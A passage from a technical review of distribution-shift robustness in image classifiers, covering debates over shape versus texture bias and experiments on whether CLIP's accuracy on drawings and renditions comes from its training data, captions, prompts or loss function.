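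Something other than shape bias must account for much of NoisyMix's gain. NoisyMix has almost the same shape bias and accuracy on ordinary images as AugMix, but its accuracy on renditions is nearly 5 points higher. That is within about 1 point of DeepAugment and AugMix combined, even though their shape bias is 20 points higher.

Networks can also improve on renditions while their shape bias falls. PyTorch's updated recipe lowered shape bias by 4 points and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.4 points. It also raised ordinary accuracy by about 4 points, which could explain the ImageNet-R gain. By contrast, the network trained only on stylized images scores 4 points higher than the baseline on renditions despite being 16 points less accurate on ordinary images, so the raw score understates its benefit for renditions.

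More shape bias does not always bring higher accuracy on ImageNet-R. In one series of adversarially trained networks, shape bias rose steadily from 21% to 72% as the attacks used in training grew stronger. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 41.0%, where shape bias was 45%, and then fell to 34.8%. Mild adversarial training improved accuracy on renditions in this series, whereas the adversarially trained network in Basart and colleagues' comparison showed no such gain.

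Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias cannot explain generalisation as a whole. In their full set of networks, those with higher shape bias tended to have lower ordinary accuracy. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated with only one group of tests (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet), and only moderately. Part of that correlation may come from the design of the tests, since Stylized-ImageNet and the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias were both made with style transfer.

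### Problems with the shape-bias score

Researchers still use cue-conflict tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for example, found that language-guided training moved networks towards shape on a smaller version. But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original test exaggerates the difference between people and networks for several reasons:

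- The borrowed "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline from the second object.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so there is more evidence for the texture answer than for the shape answer.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection. Removing background texture raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores about as much as training on stylized images did. Removing the texture did not change the networks, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a network has learned more about shape.

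Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They cut images into squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up an object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images from 16 categories. The table shows the share of their original accuracy they kept.

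| | 3 × 3 shuffle (%) | 6 × 6 shuffle (%) | Reduced texture (%) | No colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the squares of a 6 by 6 grid were shuffled. A network that recognised objects by texture alone should cope well with this, because each square keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence.

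That result rules out an extreme version of the texture hypothesis, but it does not show that shape matters more than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of its shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares. The basic ResNet-50 also lost far more accuracy than people did when texture was reduced, so it seems to depend on texture more than people do.

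The choice of images also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues mostly used images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, classes kept on average only 62% of their accuracy after smoothing.

The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results. Both studies included ResNet-50s trained with recipes that Wightman and colleagues published in 2021. Gavrikov and Keuper found that one of these recipes lowered shape bias to 13%, which suggests a stronger reliance on texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a network trained with one of the recipes lost less accuracy than the basic network when they reduced texture. The studies may have used different versions of the recipe, but a low shape-bias score does not prove that a network needs texture.

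### Shared mistakes and human categories

If texture were the main weakness of image classifiers, unusual textures should stand out among their mistakes on ordinary photographs. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 ordinary test images with three typical images of its class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, background, lighting or texture. For each factor, the group then calculated

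error ratio = error rate on images with that factor / error rate on all images.

A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, partly hidden objects, and unusual subtypes such as a different breed. Texture was one of the worst factors, but the other two were about as bad.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues analysed 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses regardless of design or training method. More training data raised accuracy across the factors, but interventions such as AutoAugment and AdvProp made no significant difference. Some augmentations had side effects, such as random colour changes, which made networks more robust to changes in colour and brightness but less robust to changes in pose. The results do not isolate the effect of texture perfectly, because ImageNet's labels are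 also less accurate for the images that models find hardest.

Geirhos and colleagues had hoped that networks that use shape would classify images more like people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested a related idea, that networks trained to resist attacks draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained classifiers disagreed. For instance, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

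On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to create the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that resisted attacks best did not agree with people more often than the rest.

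The pictures are artificial and cover only eight classes, so the disagreement is probably much smaller on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues did not measure shape bias, but Gavrikov and Keuper found a shape bias of 62%, about three times the ordinary figure, in a ResNet-50 trained against attacks of the same strength. A model can therefore be robust to attacks, and probably have a high shape bias too, while using categories quite unlike people's.

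### What the texture account leaves out

Less reliance on texture plausibly explains part of the gains from augmentation on renditions. Shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-R rise together across most augmentation methods, and stylized training helps networks recognise bare outlines. But Mummadi and colleagues showed that an augmentation can change shape bias and robustness separately, and none of these studies changed shape bias alone and then tested renditions. Training on edge maps would not settle the question, because edge maps look like drawings and a network trained on them might do well on ImageNet-Sketch simply because the pictures were familiar.

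Basart and colleagues designed StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed to leave texture unchanged, but did not measure whether they had succeeded. If they did, the texture account correctly predicts that augmentation brings little benefit on these datasets. It does not explain why error doubles on French shop fronts, and Basart and colleagues conclude that robustness involves more than texture bias.

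Less reliance on texture also does not easily explain why more data helps. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images from YFCC. It generally performed better than the baseline, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

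## What made CLIP do well on renditions

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that classified 88.9% of ImageNet-R correctly. A ResNet with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 37.7%. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text, without using ImageNet's labels. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its training task and the way it classifies, so other researchers retrained models to find out which of these differences mattered.

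### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained the two together so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of the text paired with it.

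For each picture, the model has to pick out the right text from 32,768 candidates. If xᵢ is the vector of picture i and tⱼ the vector of text j, both scaled to length 1, the probability that the model gives to text j is

p(j | i) = exp(xᵢ·tⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ·tₖ/τ),

where the number τ controls how strongly the model favours the closest match. Training raises p(i | i), the probability of the correct text, and does the same in reverse, with the model choosing a picture for each text. This is a contrastive loss, meaning that it rewards the model for telling true pairs from false ones. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement gives efficiency as the reason for choosing it. For zero-shot ImageNet classification, it was 4 to 10 times as efficient as training a model to produce the captions.

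Zero-shot classification means classifying pictures without training on labelled examples of the task. The user writes a short text, called a prompt, for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. CLIP chooses the class whose vector is closest to the picture's. The wording of prompts affects accuracy, so researchers often average the vectors of several prompts for each class.

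### The scores that reopened the question

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, a large vision transformer, with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
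| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The difference on ImageNet-A is inflated, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a similar ResNet got wrong. The other differences are still far larger than the gains from any augmentation method. Basart and colleagues had concluded that pretraining hardly helps with renditions, but only after discounting a network that was pretrained on Instagram pictures and recognised about 76% of renditions. CLIP did better still, and it also improved greatly on ObjectNet. Drawings in the training data cannot explain the gain on ObjectNet, because ObjectNet consists of photographs.

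Near-copies of test pictures in the training data probably don't explain CLIP's results either. Radford and colleagues searched for them across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no detected overlap, since its pictures are newer than CLIP's training set. The researchers could not check how many copies their search had missed among 400 million pictures, and the search did not measure how many other drawings the training data contains.

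OpenAI suggested that ordinary classifiers "cheat" by learning patterns that hold only in ImageNet. CLIP could not do this because it had not trained on ImageNet. But Radford and colleagues noted that CLIP's varied training data or its use of language could also explain its strong results on renditions.

A test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggests that CLIP did well on renditions because of its training data. In "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, less than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels. A search of the training set found almost no pictures resembling MNIST digits. The paper concludes that CLIP does little to solve the problem of poor generalisation, and that its training is instead a way to try to avoid the problem by using so much data that nearly everything is familiar.

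### Five possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to separate five possible causes:

- **The amount of data.** CLIP trained on more than 300 times as many pictures as an ordinary ImageNet model.
- **The training distribution.** The pictures came from all over the web and may have been more varied than ImageNet's.
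- **Language during training.** A caption can describe much more than a class label does.
- **Language at test time.** Prompts might make the classifier more robust.
- **The contrastive loss.** Learning by comparing pairs might produce better features than learning to predict a class.

They left out architecture and model size because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither affected CLIP's robustness. To judge the effect of dataset size, they relied on earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

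Those subsets were much smaller than 400 million pictures. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (Cherti, 2023) covers models trained on up to 2 billion. Average error on five shifted ImageNet test sets fell steadily as total training computation grew. The study compared two families of models, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version trained on public data. The fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in computation cut the error by 26% in one family and 42% in the other. Scale therefore helps reduce mistakes on drawings, but this does not contradict Fang and colleagues, because ordinary accuracy rose too and Cherti's curves do not correct for it.

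### The same pictures with captions or labels

To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues needed pictures that had both class labels and natural captions. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so the researchers used old lists of web addresses to find the original pages and recover the text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, each with its Flickr title, description and tags. The class name appears in the text for 94% of them.

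They then trained one ResNet-50 on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels, using ordinary classification. The table gives the results for both models and for some variations. One variation replaced the captions with short texts containing only the class name. Another used the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model and kept it fixed, while the image encoder started from random weights.

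| Training on ImageNet-Captions pictures | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 31.5 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Class names as captions | 50.5 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
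| Labels, 60% of the pictures | 41.2 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Labels, all the pictures | 48.7 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The model trained on captions falls between the 30% and 40% classifiers in ordinary accuracy. Interpolating between those two predicts scores of about 12% on ImageNet-R, 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ObjectNet. The caption model did slightly worse than that on renditions and sketches, and about 2 points better on ObjectNet. Using OpenAI's text encoder, which had been trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy everywhere, but the scores on renditions and sketches were still no better than interpolation predicts, so it did not make the new image encoder robust.

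Fang and colleagues conclude that captions bring no extra robustness when the pictures are the same. Their results on renditions support this well. They also write that any difference between the two kinds of model must come from the loss function. That claim is too strong, because the caption models trained for 32 epochs with one optimisation algorithm and the classifiers for 90 epochs with another. This may partly explain why the model trained on class names did 4 points worse on ImageNet-R than the classifier trained on all the pictures, even though its ordinary accuracy was slightly higher.

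All these networks also have low accuracy. OpenAI's own ResNet-50 version of CLIP scores about 60% on ImageNet, so the argument holds only if the trend among weak models continues among strong ones.

### Flickr pictures from outside ImageNet

The next experiment kept a more varied set of pictures and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from YFCC, on which CLIP training is known to produce some effective robustness. Their alternative to CLIP had two stages:

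1. They trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture.
2. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class. They discarded the rest of the text and trained the network to predict the class.

The CLIP model scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. The alternative model, without a text encoder, scored 35.7% and 18.8%. For both models, accuracy on the shifted sets was about 53% of ImageNet accuracy. A network can therefore get almost all of CLIP's robustness on this dataset from the pictures and a crude set of labels.

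This comparison is more convincing than the one with ImageNet-Captions, because it starts from a dataset that produces robustness and shows that the robustness remains without a language model. But the labels still came from captions, so the comparison does not show what would happen without any text. The average also combines renditions with other shifts, and YFCC is not an especially good source for renditions.

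### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt combinations on an already trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's prompts, bare class names and class names surrounded by random words, and varied the number of prompts and synonyms. Some choices greatly changed accuracy. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect.

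In an earlier experiment consistent with this, Radford and colleagues replaced ImageNet's class names with those of each test set, which raised accuracy by 26.9 points on one video collection and 2.3 points on ObjectNet. The change made no difference on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, which already use ImageNet's classes, so being able to rewrite the class list did not contribute to CLIP's scores on renditions.

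To test whether the contrastive loss made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues looked at networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar contrastive methods, which compare pictures with other pictures. These networks had little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture and uses no contrastive loss, had somewhat more, though still much less than CLIP. They could not explain the autoencoder's advantage.

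That left the training distribution, which Fang and colleagues call the dominant cause. They reached this conclusion largely by elimination, because OpenAI had not released its training data and outsiders could not change it and retrain the model. "Training distribution" is also a broad term that covers all aspects of the pictures in a dataset, including their subjects, styles, cameras and backgrounds. The experiments show that the choice of pictures matters much more than the captions, but they don't show which pictures matter. To find out, researchers had to remove particular kinds of picture from the training data, as in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023).

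### Mixing data sources

Fang and colleagues describe the cause as a "more diverse" training distribution, but they did not measure diversity. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly. They trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on image-caption pairs from six sources, with 5 to 15 million pairs from each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock.

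No data source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the other three. All six sources produced the same trend on ImageNetV2, so that test would not have shown the differences between them.

Nguyen and colleagues then mixed YFCC and LAION in equal parts, keeping the total at 15 million pictures. The mixture's trend line fell between the lines for the two sources, though it should have matched or beaten the better source if variety itself made models robust. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's, and using all 30 million pictures left it in the middle. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave the same line as training one model on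 both.

They explain this with a model of two classes, similar to the one that Miller and colleagues used. Each dataset has a direction that separates its classes: θ for the training data, θ₁ for the ordinary test set and θ₂ for the shifted one. The numbers ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes separate in each test set. Accuracies on the two tests then follow

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ [ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

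Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and the cosine is larger when two directions are closer. The number of training pictures cancels out, so the slope depends only on how well the training data aligns with each test set. Mixing two sources averages their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the mixture's slope lies between the two original slopes.

On this account, a dataset improves effective robustness on drawings because it resembles the drawings in the test set, and adding unrelated photographs dilutes the benefit. A model trained on a large mixture may still recognise more drawings than one trained on a small amount of the best source, because it is more accurate overall.

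### A hundred classes and 2.4 million pictures

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) doubted that trends among models with such low accuracy would continue among strong ones. They reduced the task to 100 ImageNet classes, which a network can learn well from much less data. Their training collection, JANuS, combines ImageNet pictures with pictures of the same classes from OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. The table shows results for ResNet-50s trained as ordinary classifiers. Accuracy under shift is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

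| Training data | Approximate number of pictures | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| + OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| + LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more YFCC pictures | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
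| ImageNet-21K and ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

JANuS and the full ImageNet are about the same size, but the network trained on JANuS scores 15 points higher under shift and 5 points lower on ordinary photographs. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' view that the choice of pictures matters. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because every JANuS picture is meant to show one of the 100 tested classes, while only about a tenth of ImageNet's pictures do. The same problem affects the paper's main claim, that a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million pictures is about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million, because CLIP's pictures had to cover far more than 100 classes.

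Feuer and colleagues also trained CLIP-style models on the same data and found that these models were never more robust than the classifiers, and were less robust with 480,000 or more pictures. Joshi and Hegde (2022) had reported a similar result for classifiers whose labels came from scanning captions for class names. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent.

In their 2023 study, Feuer and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues about how completely data explains robustness. In the JANuS experiments, a small vision transformer averaged 46.4% under shift, 19 points below the ResNet-50, although its ordinary accuracy was also 8.5 points lower. Among models trained only on ImageNet, VGG-16, an old convolutional network, averaged 36.3% on renditions across three lists of classes, while VOLO-D5, a recent transformer, averaged 65.2%. These scores are not adjusted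 for VOLO-D5's higher accuracy on ordinary photographs, but Feuer and colleagues write that its gain under shift is out of proportion to that improvement, and that the usual trend line no longer fits some of the newest designs.

### Whether better captions would help

Most captions in these experiments described their images poorly. In ImageNet-Captions, a photograph of a rocking chair has the title "Silent Rocker" and a description about somebody's mother leaving a building. Replacing such text with the class name alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%. Fang and colleagues therefore showed that typical Flickr text adds no robustness, but not whether careful descriptions would.

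There is some evidence that better captions would help. According to Feuer and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP-style training produced more robust models than SimCLR when the dataset was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent. However, they tested models after transferring them to new tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues studied zero-shot classification. SimCLR also uses no text at all. A caption that names the object supplies both a label and a description, so the advantage over SimCLR could come from either. Fang and colleagues compared CLIP-style training with classifiers that had labels, which is a stricter test of what a full caption adds, but they tested only bad captions.

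### What fine-tuning does

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than the best models trained for it, so users often adapt it using ImageNet's labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues did this by training a linear classifier on the fixed image encoder. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. But it fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy improved only on pictures collected in nearly the same way as the new training data.

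Training the whole network has a similar effect. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages accuracy over five test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Fine-tuning OpenAI's large CLIP model raised ImageNet accuracy from 75% to 85% but lowered this average from 72% to 67%. The loss varies with the original training data. Fine-tuning the same design after training on 400 million LAION pictures left the average unchanged at 64%.

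CLIP loses only a small part of its advantage on renditions when it is adapted to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues write that its advantage in effective robustness is almost entirely gone after full adaptation, but that is true only of their average over seven test sets. Subtracting the losses above from the zero-shot scores leaves the adapted model with about 84% on ImageNet-R and 57% on ImageNet-Sketch. The ConvNeXt-B that Pinto and colleagues tested, which has the same ImageNet accuracy and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, scores 62.5% and 48.6%. *Interpreting CLIP* compares models that are closer in design. A medium-sized transformer pretrained on 2 billion LAION pictures and then fine-tuned scores 81% on ImageNet and 58% on the shifted sets, while the same transformer trained only on ImageNet scores 80% and 41%.

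A simple method can recover some of the loss. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, describes how Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model has weights

(1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either of the originals. According to Roschkowski, this gave a good balance between accuracy on the new task and accuracy under shift. Feuer and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They write that this and related methods closed the gap but did not reproduce the robustness of zero-shot CLIP.

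### How much room the tests have left

In 2021, CLIP misclassified 11% of ImageNet-R, 28% of ObjectNet and 40% of ImageNet-Sketch. Some of those errors were due to wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 1.5% of ImageNet-R's labels and 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch's are wrong, so a perfect classifier would score at most about 98% on the first and 94% on the second. CLIP could therefore improve by roughly 10 points on ImageNet-R and 34 on ImageNet-Sketch. The limit for ImageNet-Sketch is probably lower than 94%, since it includes dog breeds that people could hardly tell apart in a drawing.

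Newer training data has already reduced the room for improvement. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that a model with the same general design as OpenAI's large CLIP model, but trained on the public DataComp collection, averages 76% on the five shifted sets, compared with 72% for OpenAI's. On ImageNet-R, the remaining differences between strong models are small enough that wrong and ambiguous labels could account for much of them. ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet had more room to distinguish between strong models.

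## Retraining without renditions

CLIP may score highly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch because it learned from photographs how to recognise drawings, or because its training data included many drawings. Fang and colleagues had traced its robustness to its training images but had not shown which images mattered.

Training data can contain copies or near-copies of the test images (sample contamination) or other images in the same style (domain contamination). A web dataset with no copies of ImageNet-Sketch images could still contain millions of sketches. To find out how much each kind of contamination matters, researchers removed images from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. They used LAION-400M because OpenAI has not released CLIP's original training data.

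### Removing the images closest to the test sets

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared images by passing them through the image encoder of an existing CLIP model. The similarity s(a, b) of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is at most 1, and it reflects both what the pictures show and their style. The nearest-neighbour similarity of a test image t to a training set D is its similarity to the closest image in that set:

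s(t, D) = max s(t, x), over all images x in D.

About 98% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and 88% of the images in ImageNet-R have a closer match in LAION-400M than in ImageNet's training set. For ordinary ImageNet test images, the figure is 17%. LAION-400M also has near-copies of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images (3.1%) and 297 ImageNet-R images (1%).

A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on test images that had close matches in LAION. It correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy. But near-copies are too rare to explain the overall score. Even if accuracy on them fell from 69% to 35%, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch as a whole would fall by only about 1 percentage point.

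This pattern does not prove that similar training images help, because a typical drawing of a common object may be easy to recognise and also resemble many images online. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed 50, 100 or 150 million images and retrained the model each time. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first than when they removed images at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images raised accuracy slightly, from 48.6% to 50.2%.

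Their main experiment made LAION no closer to a test set than ImageNet is:

1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and very similar images, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image t, they calculated s(t, ImageNet), its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image.
3. They deleted every LAION image x for which s(t, x) was higher than that.
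4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

The table shows the results for a medium-sized vision transformer. The last row is for a model trained on data pruned against six test sets at once, including ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

| Test set used for pruning | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
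| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| All six | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on sketches and 3.4 points on renditions, but the model was still far more accurate than an ordinary classifier. The group estimated from the trend for models trained on ImageNet that a classifier with 68.3% ordinary accuracy would recognise about 14% of the sketches, compared with 44.8% for the pruned CLIP. They concluded that highly similar images are not the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

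The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, pruning removes the sketches that most resemble it, but sketches of other animals and objects stay in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured how CLIP performs on an unfamiliar style.

Pruning also matches only the distance to the closest image, not the number of images nearby. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images with more than 90% of the similarity needed for removal, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

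### Separating photographs from renditions

To test domain contamination, researchers had to remove renditions of every subject, whether or not they resembled a test image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2024) did this using the same texture rule as for the test sets. Images with fine texture count as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. Realistic computer graphics and watermarked photographs are therefore natural. A blurry or heavily edited photograph can fall into any of the three groups, depending on how much texture is left.

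The group labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that sort images by style. They set the confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were correct. At that threshold, the classifier for natural images accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the one for renditions accepted 35% of the renditions. Running the classifiers on LAION-200M produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The other 64% of the images went into neither set.

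LAION-Natural probably contains some renditions. On a separate test set, 95% of the images accepted as natural were correct, rather than 98%. The error rate in LAION-Natural should be lower, because only a third of the test set was natural, while LAION is closer to half. But even a 1% error rate would mean more than half a million wrongly included images, some of which could be drawings.

The classifiers also showed that the earlier pruning had so little effect because it left most renditions in the data. Pruning against all six test sets left about 12 million clear renditions, three quarters of those in LAION-200M. Renditions made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, compared with 7.9% before pruning. The pruned dataset was no closer to any test image than ImageNet's training set was, but ImageNet's has only about 5,000 renditions by the same strict standard.

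The group's two results are therefore compatible. The 2023 experiment shows that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a very similar one, but not that it can do so without having seen any sketches.

### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images from LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions. They compared each model with one trained on the same number of random images from LAION-200M. On cleaned test sets of natural images, the LAION-Natural models were at least about as accurate as the LAION-200M models. On most cleaned test sets of renditions, they were only about 40% as accurate.

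The ratio stayed about the same at every size from 4 to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not close the gap. But the largest of these training sets is only a seventh the size of OpenAI's.

The group also replaced 13 or 16 million of LAION-Natural's images with renditions, keeping the total at 57 million. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five parts of DomainNet, a dataset of 345 kinds of object in photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles.

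| Training data (57 million images) | Natural, original sets (%) | Renditions, original sets (%) | Natural, cleaned sets (%) | Renditions, cleaned sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| With 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| With 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

This is the most direct evidence that renditions in the training data explain much of CLIP's success on these tests. Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than 1 point. Both models had the same design, training method and number of training images. The LAION-Natural model did best on the cleaned natural sets, so a general weakness cannot explain its poor result on renditions.

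Training on random LAION images worked almost as well as training on the mixture with 13 million renditions, although the random set had only 4.5 to 7.9 million by the classifiers' estimate. Ambiguous images may explain this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect pictures with both natural and drawn elements to help a lot, but they did not test this. The classifiers may also have missed many renditions. About a quarter of the 19,000 LAION images labelled by hand were renditions, and the group describes those images as random. If the random training set had the same share, it contained about 15 million renditions, which would explain its high score.

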